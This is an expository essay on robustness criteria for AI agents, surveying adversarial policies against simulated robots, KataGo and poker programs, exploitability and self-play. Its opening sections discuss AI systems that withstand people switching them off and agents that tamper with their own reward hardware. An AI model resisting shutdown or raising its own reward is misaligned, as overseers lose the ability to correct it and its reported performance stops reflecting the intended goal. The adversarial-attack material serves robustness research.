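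The combined target need not be either program's own target. If the second program can change the estimate by only 0.003 per pass, it can't hold the estimate at 1, because the loop adds 0.004 there. Starting from the square root of two, the estimate settles at about 1.16, where the two changes cancel out.

A commenter under Flint's essay passed on a similar example from a colleague. A satellite with correction rockets tends to stay in its orbit, and the drag of the thin upper atmosphere is a perturbation. But if we describe the same physical system with a pile of scrap on the Earth's surface as the target, the drag takes the satellite there and the rockets are the perturbation.

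The choice matters most when the perturbation is a person switching off an AI. Also commenting on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system for that task, and that it performs better the faster the system reaches its target and the more perturbations the system withstands. Shah expected AIs to become more robust as they became more general, and noted that the perturbations they withstand might include people trying to turn them off, which could result in a strong optimizing system for a task nobody wanted.

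In this argument, the people are outside the system, as they are in a fix that Shah suggested for a different problem. Shah's definition would count an accounting program as an optimizing AI, because the program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. Shah thought that requiring robustness to perturbations in any human behavior might exclude the program. But if "any" means the worst case and human behavior includes pressing the off switch, only an AI that people cannot stop would meet this requirement.

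In reply, Flint considered adding an AI to a system that already includes a person pursuing some goal. Flint suggested calling the AI aligned if it leaves the system's target set unchanged and affects only how quickly or robustly the system gets there. Under this definition, switching off the AI can be one way the system reaches its target. If the person would have stopped the project and the AI prevents this, the AI has changed the target set and is not aligned.

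Ngo's objection about off switches was that the size of a perturbation means little without knowing which part does the optimizing. This applies whichever side of the boundary the person is on. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning toward a goal, rather than by outcomes.

Another way to compare perturbations is by how much search it takes to find them. Suppose a robot has eight billion bits of memory and flipping one of them disables it. A random flip has a one in eight billion chance of hitting that bit. An adversary without a map of the memory may need billions of tests to find it, while one with a map needs a single flip. The physical change that disables the robot is the same in each case. This measure doesn't require anyone to say which part of the robot optimizes, but it depends on what the adversary knows, so it is not a property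 of the robot alone.

### Adversaries with goals of their own

Few real adversaries want a system to fail for its own sake. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated essay on a personal blog, gives the adversary its own reward to maximize. The adversary's reward is the exact negative of the system's only in a zero-sum game. In one example, a propagandist uses fake accounts to "like" certain posts so that a recommendation program will promote them. The propagandist wants views, and any damage to the recommendations is a side effect.

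At the other extreme, the perturber is the agent itself. The essay considers an agent whose reward comes from hardware it can alter. The reward it receives is the intended reward plus whatever tampering adds. A hostile adversary would tamper to minimize this total, but the agent would tamper to maximize it. Training the agent to withstand hostile tampering therefore gives it no reason to avoid tampering to raise its own reward.

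As a remedy, the essay proposes an agent whose actions don't depend on the state of the reward hardware, and argues that such an agent has no incentive to tamper. But an agent that always sets its reward to the maximum, whatever the current reading, meets this condition and still tampers.

Most adversaries fall between these extremes. Suppose an adversary can choose among three perturbations. They leave the system with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the adversary values them at 1, 3 and 2.9. It chooses the second, so the system scores 0.5. The worst-case score of 0 is a correct lower bound for every adversary limited to these three choices, but it is too pessimistic for this one. If the adversary valued the third perturbation at 3.1 instead of 2.9, it would choose that one, and the system's score would drop to 0. Here, as in Garrabrant's example of the numbers farthest from 0.499, a slight change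 in the goal leads a thorough search to a completely different choice.

A system can also become safer from such an adversary even if it withstands no more perturbations than before. Suppose a burglar disables a shop's alarm to steal the cash. If the owner takes the cash home every night, the alarm is still as easy to disable, but the burglar no longer has a reason to do it.

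## An opponent's moves as perturbations

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the adversary's goal really is the opposite of the agent's. The definition from *The ground of optimization* can be applied by treating the agent and the board as the system and the opponent's moves as perturbations. The agent's policy, π, is fixed, and the opponent's policy, σ, supplies the moves. The agent's expected payoff, v(π, σ), replaces the success score S(x, w). The opponent is a reactive adversary because σ can respond to everything the opponent has seen. The perturbation class is the set of policies the opponent may use.

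The basin of attraction has no direct counterpart in a game. It depends on what the system does when nothing disturbs it, but a game of chess cannot continue if the opponent never moves. A basin in a game must therefore be defined relative to a stated class of opponents, as the set of positions from which π reaches the target against every opponent in the class.

### Scoring a policy

The three criteria carry over directly:

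- Worst case: the minimum of v(π, σ) over every policy σ that the rules allow.
- Average case: the expected value of v(π, σ) when σ comes from a stated population of opponents.
- Quantile: the highest payoff that π achieves against at least a share 1 − α of that population.

The best response to π is the opponent policy that minimizes π's payoff. The value of the game is the highest worst-case payoff of any policy, and the exploitability of π is that value minus π's payoff against its best response.

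Once the agent's policy π is fixed, finding the best response is a one-player problem, because the agent's replies become part of the opponent's environment. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train a program to solve this problem. The amount the program wins is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better response may exist.

Nobody knows the exact value of most large games, but testing the agent on both sides gives its total shortfall without that value. The two sides' values add up to zero, so they cancel when the two shortfalls are added, leaving the total winnings of the two best responses.

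Testing against a population of opponents gives an estimate with less computation. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 bots, most of them written for competitions in the early 2000s, and measured a player's average result against them and its worst result against any one of them. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used the same measures and pointed out that a player can beat most of the population while losing heavily to one member. Both groups also added the average and worst results, giving them equal weight.

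A player's worst result against a population can understate how exploitable the player is. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each bot separately, the best new opponent won an average of about 420 points per 1,000-round match, compared with about 316 for the best opponent already in the population.

### Games in which players see everything

In a game of perfect information, players move in turn and see the whole position. If such a game has no chance moves and always ends with one winner, every position is a forced win for exactly one player.

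Nim is a simple example. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If one heap is left, the player to move wins by taking all of it. If two heaps of one counter each are left, the player to move has to leave a single counter, and loses. With heaps of one and two, the player to move wins by taking one counter from the larger heap, which leaves the opponent in that losing position.

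The general argument, called backward induction, works the same way. We first label every final position with its winner. Then we take any position whose next positions all have labels. If the player to move can reach a position with their own label, they can win, so we give the position that label. Otherwise every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, so we give it the opponent's label. Because the game always ends, this procedure reaches every position and gives it exactly one label. The same backward calculation solves reachability games.

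*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) shows that Ernst Zermelo did not use backward induction in his 1913 paper on chess, though many textbooks credit the method to that paper. He was more interested in how many moves a forced win could take. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. By then, László Kalmár had sorted positions into three sets: those that one player can win, those that the other can win, and those from which both can avoid losing. The third set is empty in games like Nim.

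These labels describe what a perfect player can achieve, but the basin of one fixed, imperfect policy can be much smaller. Zhou and Riis (2022) illustrate this in *Impartial Games* with a Nim position that has one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. If there are 100 heaps of one, the first player should take the whole heap of two. Every later move removes one counter, so the first player also takes the last. An agent that has memorized this opening beats every opponent from this position.

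With 99 heaps of one, the same opening, taking both counters from the heap of two, loses to every opponent, even one that moves at random. The correct move is to take only one. A perfect player who moves first wins with any number of heaps of one, but the agent that always takes both counters wins only if that number is even.

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that legal play can reach. A champion's basin only has to include the starting position, while an expert's is as large as the perfect player's.

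Exploitability is a crude measure for such games. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a suitable opponent can beat either. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to find a way to win, by the amount of training an opponent needs to do so.

### Hidden and simultaneous moves

Backward induction does not solve rock–paper–scissors, because neither player sees the other's choice before moving. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the agent had to announce its move first, the opponent could always win, and the agent would get −1. If the opponent had to announce first, the agent would get +1.

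The gap closes if the players may randomize. In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which applies to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many deterministic policies:

max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of v(π, σ).

On the left, the agent commits to its probabilities and the opponent then picks a best response. On the right, the opponent commits first. Both sides equal the value of the game, so revealing the probabilities does not hurt a player who has chosen them well. But an opponent who sees the outcome of the random draw before moving can win every round of rock–paper–scissors.

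The minimax policy in rock–paper–scissors is to play each move with probability 1/3. Whatever the opponent does, the agent wins, draws and loses with equal probability, so its expected payoff is 0. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy has an expected payoff of 0 against an opponent who also plays each move with probability 1/3.

Suppose that 60% of a population always plays scissors, 20% always rock and 20% always paper. Always playing rock wins against 60%, draws with 20% and loses to 20%, for an average payoff of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. An opponent's best response to this strategy is to play paper every time, which reduces its payoff to −1. A compromise is to play rock two thirds of the time and scissors the rest.

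| Policy | Average over the population | Quantile with α at 25% | Against its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | +0.27 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the game is 0, so each policy's exploitability is the last figure with its sign reversed. The compromise has two thirds of the average gain of always playing rock and a third of its exploitability. But it ranks last by the quantile because it loses on average to both the rock players and the paper players, who together make up 40% of the population, while always playing rock loses to only 20%.

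A single opponent who mixes the moves in the same proportions gives the same averages. One of Lanctot and colleagues' 43 bots plays this way.

A random policy can be difficult to carry out. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had language models play a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In the symmetric version, each player should choose each option half the time. When the model Gemma 4 reasoned before answering as the matching player, it picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each option first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each exactly 50% of the time, but an opponent who knew the order could have won every time. Access to a random-number generator helped the tested models follow stated probabilities much more closely, but most of them remained exploitable when they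 had to choose the probabilities themselves.

### What an agent can be sure of reaching

No policy can force a win at rock–paper–scissors. If winning is the target, even the minimax policy fails the worst-case criterion, because it wins only a third of its rounds on average. It cannot guarantee avoiding a loss in a given round either, only an expected payoff of at least zero.

Over a long match, this guarantee becomes more like convergence. If the opponent cannot predict the random choices, the minimax policy's total after 1,000 rounds stays within 50 points of zero about 95% of the time, however the opponent plays. An average payoff close to zero is therefore a target that the policy reaches with probability approaching one as the match gets longer. Winning the match is not such a target, because the policy wins just under half of 1,000-round matches, even against someone who always plays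 rock.

The target can change if the class of opponents is smaller. Suppose each opponent picks one move and repeats it for the whole match. An agent that always plays whatever beats the opponent's last move then wins every round after the first, so it meets the worst-case criterion for this class with winning the match as its target. If the class includes every policy, the same agent can lose every round after the first because its next move is predictable. For example, an opponent that has just played rock can play scissors next to beat the agent's paper.

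In noughts and crosses, each player can force a draw, so neither can force a win. A perfect player can therefore guarantee only the target of not losing. This guarantee is stronger than the one in rock–paper–scissors because it holds in every game, not only on average. The same player may still win most games against a population of beginners, so winning could be the target under an average-case or quantile criterion.

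The target set therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the agent and the rules, so a claim that a game-playing system tends toward winning must specify a class of opponents. *The ground of optimization* treats the target set as a feature of the whole system, which works for games if the opponent is part of that system. If the opponent supplies the perturbations instead, changing the perturbation class can affect which targets the system can reach, as well as how robustly it reaches them.

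### How opponents differ from noise

An opponent can learn from earlier games, whereas random noise with a fixed distribution stays the same however long an agent uses one policy. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a rock–paper–scissors bot that counts how often a player shows each of three habits: repeating their last move, switching to the move that beats it, or switching to the move it beats. The bot predicts that the player will follow the most frequent habit and plays to beat it. Each use of a habit raises its count, so the chance that the same habit will win the next round can only stay the same or fall.

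An average over past rounds can therefore overstate how well a policy will do. Always playing rock should earn about 400 points in 1,000 rounds against the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time. But against all 43 of Lanctot and colleagues' bots, the same policy lost by an average of 610 points, because many of them detect such patterns.

A learning opponent can be predictable too. A player who keeps the same three counts knows which move the bot will choose next, unless the highest count is tied, and can beat it. The strongest competition bots combine prediction with protection against being predicted. One of them, Greenberg, won by an average of 288 points per match, and no other bot in the population beat it by more than about 4 points on average. Hand-written bots can therefore achieve both a high average and a good worst case within a known population, but these results are little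 evidence of how Greenberg would do against an opponent written specifically to beat it.

Opponents are also more restricted than many kinds of noise. In Go, an opponent can only place a stone legally or pass, and cannot move the agent's stones or alter the agent's memory. It can still steer the game toward positions that the agent has rarely or never encountered.

Timbers and colleagues found an example when they trained a program to beat their own version of AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. This opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The AlphaZero agent predicted a win until the end but lost, because the scoring rules in use counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. With those stones removed, the agent would have won. The researchers' best guess is that such boards came up only at the start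 of the agent's training, and that it had since lost the ability to predict that passing there would lose.

Unlike noise, an opponent is trying to win and can make mistakes that help the agent. Suppose it is the agent's turn in Nim with two heaps of two counters. A perfect opponent wins from here whatever the agent does, so the worst-case criterion gives every move the same score. Averaging over an opponent who chooses legal moves at random does distinguish between the moves, because the agent wins two times in three if it takes one counter, but only half the time if it takes a whole heap.

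How much a minimax policy gains from an opponent's errors varies greatly from game to game. In rock-paper-scissors, as Timbers and colleagues point out, the minimax policy of playing each move a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In their experiments with Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, a nearly unexploitable policy won about 30% of what a best response would have won against a weak trained player. In Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%.

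### Beating past copies

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which each new version trains against an earlier version of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play assumes the game is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if a policy that beats a second policy also beats everything that the second one beats. In such a game, improving against the latest version means improving against the earlier ones too.

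This assumption fails in rock–paper–scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats the one before it, yet all of them have an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) extends the point to any learner that settles on a fixed strategy in an intransitive game, because a second learner can find a strategy that beats it. Randomizing can prevent this, but a learner that randomizes still falls far short of winning every game.

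Testing against all past versions, not only the latest one, would expose the cycle in rock–paper–scissors but can miss a longer cycle. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes games of any size in which each strategy beats the one before it and loses to the one after it. Suppose there are 100 strategies, the first beats the last, and all other pairings are draws. Self-play that starts with strategy 1 and always moves to the best response reaches strategy 99 without any version losing to a past one. At each step, the next strategy in the cycle would beat the current version every time, but tests against past versions cannot reveal this because that strategy has not yet appeared.

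Mixing the strategies in a cycle can be much safer than playing any one of them. Someone who picks one of the 100 strategies at random has an expected payoff of 0 against each of them, just as an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors does. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies instead of the latest one. When both players do this in a finite two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach minimax strategies.

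Real games usually combine skill with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games can be split into a transitive part, where a single rating determines the result, and a cyclic part, where each player's wins and losses cancel out across all players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found and counted cycles of three strategies in records of human games from two online chess sites.

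Even without cycles, beating past copies does not limit an agent's exploitability, because there may be a much stronger opponent that self-play has not produced. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim, where the correct move in any position is easy to calculate. With seven heaps, the agent's rating against its past copies rose for roughly 420 rounds of training before leveling off, but its neural network still identified the winning player only about 50% of the time, which is close to chance. The rating measured progress only against opponents that had learned in the same way, so it could rise while the agent still understood the game poorly.

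## Trained players against ordinary and searching opponents

To estimate a policy's worst-case score in a large game, researchers freeze the policy, which they call the victim, and train an opponent to beat it. They can then compare that opponent's results against the victim with those of ordinary opponents.

### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In the other contests, robots take penalty kicks or wrestle. The victims came from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play against past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues trained each new opponent for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. The new opponent could play the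 victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's network weights.

The ordinary blocker from the earlier project stopped the runner in 47% of contests. The new blocker stopped the runner in 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would make the runner fall, using one blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each stopped the runner less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls. The evidence is weaker for penalty kicks, where random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

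To check whether the new blocker was simply getting in the way, they also hid each blocker's position from the runner by substituting a fixed, typical value. The ordinary blocker then won 78% of contests instead of 47%, but the runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, so the new blocker's success had depended on what the runner saw.

In wrestling, the attack worked much less well on four-legged robots than on humanoids. Gleave and colleagues connect this with the number of dimensions of the victim's observations that the opponent controls, which is 15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

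A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls, so the trained opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of contests. Against the other two victims, the trained opponent won only 62% and 45% of contests, less than the best ordinary opponents won. For those two victims, the ordinary opponents' results are better evidence about the worst case than the trained opponent's.

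The runner in You Shall Not Pass wins 53% of contests against the ordinary blocker but only 14% against the new one, so its worst-case score is at most 14%. If one opponent in 100 were the new blocker and the rest were ordinary, the runner's average would be 52.6% and its 5% quantile over opponents would be 53%. The average and the quantile would therefore show little of the weakness unless such opponents were common.

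Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the new blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the runner no longer played well against the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers helped, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% in the same set of tests. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they found new blockers that won at least as often as the first one had. These blockers lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

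### A superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo's neural network proposes moves, and a search then explores what could follow them. Its developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

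The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position during training but could not see the network's weights. It started training against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, and the game ended under scoring rules that gave KataGo nothing for areas containing the adversary's stones. Even a little search defeated this strategy, as did forbidding KataGo from passing early.

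Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It entices KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of its own groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chances of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also beats KataGo without the passing rule:

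| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo, using a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

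Training the second adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go poorly. It reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and it lost to one of the researchers, who is also a novice. Amateurs can therefore beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

Simple opponents rarely found a weakness. Wang and colleagues tried opponents that played random legal moves, played around the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo used at least four visits. Without search, though, a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game against random moves. The passing rule stopped these losses, so even a random opponent can expose a flaw that is common enough.

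The ring trick was much rarer. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the trick against it before their work. KataGo would therefore have passed an average-case test against ordinary players, and also a quantile test that ignored even a tiny share of them. But its worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits is below 3%. If the players alternate colors, perfect play wins at least half of all games, so KataGo falls at least 47 percentage points short of perfect play.

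It is harder to say how much search improves the worst case, because the adversary trained against KataGo with at most 131,072 visits and predicted KataGo's replies as though it did no search. An adversary trained against ten million visits might win more than 72% of its games.

The method also works without a copy of the victim. The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. The same player beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win.

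### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 of its games against the new network at 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defense and two others. They wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a human would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an opponent against, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The last two aims measure robustness by the compute an attack or a defense needs, so they allow for degrees, while a worst-case criterion gives only a pass or a fail.

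The second defense ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well new attacks worked against each defense.

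| Defended program | New attack | Attack's win rate (program's visits) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
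| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Training this adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim.

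A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. A separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the program that came out of the nine rounds, at 4,096 visits, and had stopped improving. The last adversary in the series won 42% against the same program at sixteen times as many visits, after training with 26% of the victim's computing power.

The same program beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it would score well on an average or a quantile over those attacks, even though it fails against new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defense.

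In a comment on the forum post *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer explained why the defenses generalize poorly. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture, which allows a huge number of combinations. These rarely occur in self-play, so the network learns little about them, even though it does well on the positions that self-play produces. Each adversary probably finds and exploits one or two flaws and misses the many others.

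Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). On 24 recorded games from the original ring adversary, this cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new adversary against the combined network, so its worst-case performance could be much worse than this suggests. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one at 65,536 visits.

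KataGo remains far ahead of humans in ordinary strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap and had studied KataGo for months, according to the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap at about 18 points. Before the match, Shin called winning an even game currently impossible, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Yet an expert using the ring trick had beaten a KataGo bot that started nine stones ahead. Shin's match does not test whether later KataGo networks can withstand a trained adversary. None of the defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood one.

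### Poker programs

Poker researchers have aimed at low exploitability from the start. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the simplest form that people commonly play, has two players and fixed bet sizes, and is small enough for a computer to calculate an exact best response to any strategy. In 2015, the program Cepheus essentially solved the game, so even a best response gains almost nothing against it. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the solution took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. An exact best-response calculation covers every possible opponent, whereas a strategy that has withstood many attacks may still be vulnerable to an untried one.

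In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any number of chips, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em to more than 10¹⁶⁰. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a much smaller version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game.

Lisý and Bowling tested such programs with a method they call local best response. The tester knows how likely the program is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible hands. After each action, the tester uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand, then chooses the reply that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. Since the tester plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

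Results are measured in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt. The other bet is half as large, so a player who always folds immediately loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. In the 2016 annual competition, every match between two of the top three programs was decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Yet Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested could be made to lose several big blinds per hand, more than it would have lost by always folding.

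Each of the top programs looked close to unbeatable when judged by its average result against the other leaders, or by a quantile of those results. By the worst-case criterion, the ones tested did worse than a player who never looks at the cards. The test assumes that the opponent knows the program's probabilities exactly, so it doesn't show how much an opponent without that knowledge would win.

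Researchers disagree about what causes the losses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes them to translating between the small game and the real one, while Lisý and Bowling found that grouping hands increased them considerably more than restricting bets did.

Lisý and Bowling also applied their method to a player who always calls, matching every bet and never folding. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it has the better chance of winning. It bets on half of all hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing one quarter. With 200 big blinds at stake, it gains

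½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

The local method won 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet too early, and 49 when it had to wait until the third round to bet. It won nothing when it could only fold or call. The victim was equally exploitable in all three cases, so the results differed because of which attacks the method was allowed to try.

A later program, DeepStack, did much better on the same kind of test. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the local method lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand to the program, and concludes that either the program is substantially less exploitable than earlier ones or finding its weaknesses takes a tester that looks further ahead. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a stronger kind of test, in which a learning program trains against the victim, much as in the Go experiments, though this also gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

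*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) measured exploitability in a smaller no-limit game, flop hold'em. The calculated strategy was exploitable for less than 0.001 big blinds per hand if the opponent used only the bet sizes in the simplified game. To handle other bets, the program searched ahead to a limited depth, where it let the opponent choose among several ways of continuing. The more continuations it allowed, the less exploitable it became. With only one, it was more exploitable than an older method that did no search during play.

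### The cost of training for the worst case

Protection against an adversary can reduce ordinary performance, slightly with some defenses and much more with others. The rule against early passing had a small effect, as KataGo with the rule still won 46% of 1,000 games against KataGo without it.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured the trade-off between reward and robustness in simulated robots that learn to move. The adversary makes small changes to what the robot observes, rather than acting as an opposing player. Standard training maximizes reward without disturbances, while robust training maximizes reward under the most harmful changes. The researchers tested both kinds of policy without disturbances, under random changes and under five kinds of attack. The last column shows the lowest average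 reward across these tests.

| Robot | Training | Undisturbed | Random changes | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Hopper | Robust | 2,101 | 2,058 | 1,001 |
| Walker | Standard | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| Walker | Robust | 2,095 | 1,815 | 1,270 |
| Half-cheetah | Standard | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Half-cheetah | Robust | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Ant | Standard | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |
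| Ant | Robust | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,648 |

Random changes reduced the standard policies' reward by at most 12%, while the worst attack cut it by more than 90%. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) had already reported that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise. Robust training raised the worst result for all four robots but lowered their reward without disturbances by 32% to 72%.

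On average, which policy is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the hopper faces its worst attack in a share q of runs and no disturbance in the rest. The two kinds of training give equal average reward when

3,081(1 − q) + 79q = 2,101(1 − q) + 1,001q,

which makes q about 52%. The corresponding shares are 44% for the ant, 73% for the walker and 74% for the half-cheetah. If attacks are rarer than this, standard training has the higher average, although robust training still wins by the worst-case criterion. The quantile criterion would need the distribution of rewards across runs, which averages don't provide. The last column is also only an upper bound on each policy's true worst case.

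The loss in performance may come from the training method more than from robustness itself. In Li and colleagues' formal model, the changes are too small to alter which action is best, so a single policy is optimal both with and without an adversary. They argue that this policy is hard to find when training against the strongest adversaries, because training gets stuck at policies that are robust but have low reward. They therefore adjust the adversary's strength during training, and report consistently better results than with ordinary robust training.

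Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, study another reason that making a policy robust can lower its ordinary performance. Limiting how sharply a policy's actions respond to any change in its input can make it robust, but also rules out some good policies. They prove that applying the same limit only in the directions an adversary would follow never reduces ordinary performance more than applying it in all directions, and can reduce it less.

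Training on random disturbances avoids searching for an adversary, but it may protect a policy only slightly. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a player's available actions in Leduc hold'em. Under this attack, the player scored −2.45 with no defense and −1.82 after training in which actions disappeared at random. Training with a collection of random but persistent removals did not help, and the player scored −2.64.

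## Which criterion suits a game-playing agent

KataGo is stronger than any human when judged by its average or quantile score against ordinary opponents, but it scores close to zero when judged by its worst case. There are serious arguments for each criterion, and each gives strange results in some cases.

### Worst case

A competent opponent looks for weaknesses, and a worst-case score measures how much it can gain by finding them. The score requires no assumption about who the opponents will be. The poker program Cepheus loses almost nothing to its best response, so it loses almost nothing to any opponent, even one who has studied its whole strategy. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the corresponding rule for decisions under uncertainty, maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950. The decision-maker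 picks the option whose lowest possible payoff is highest.

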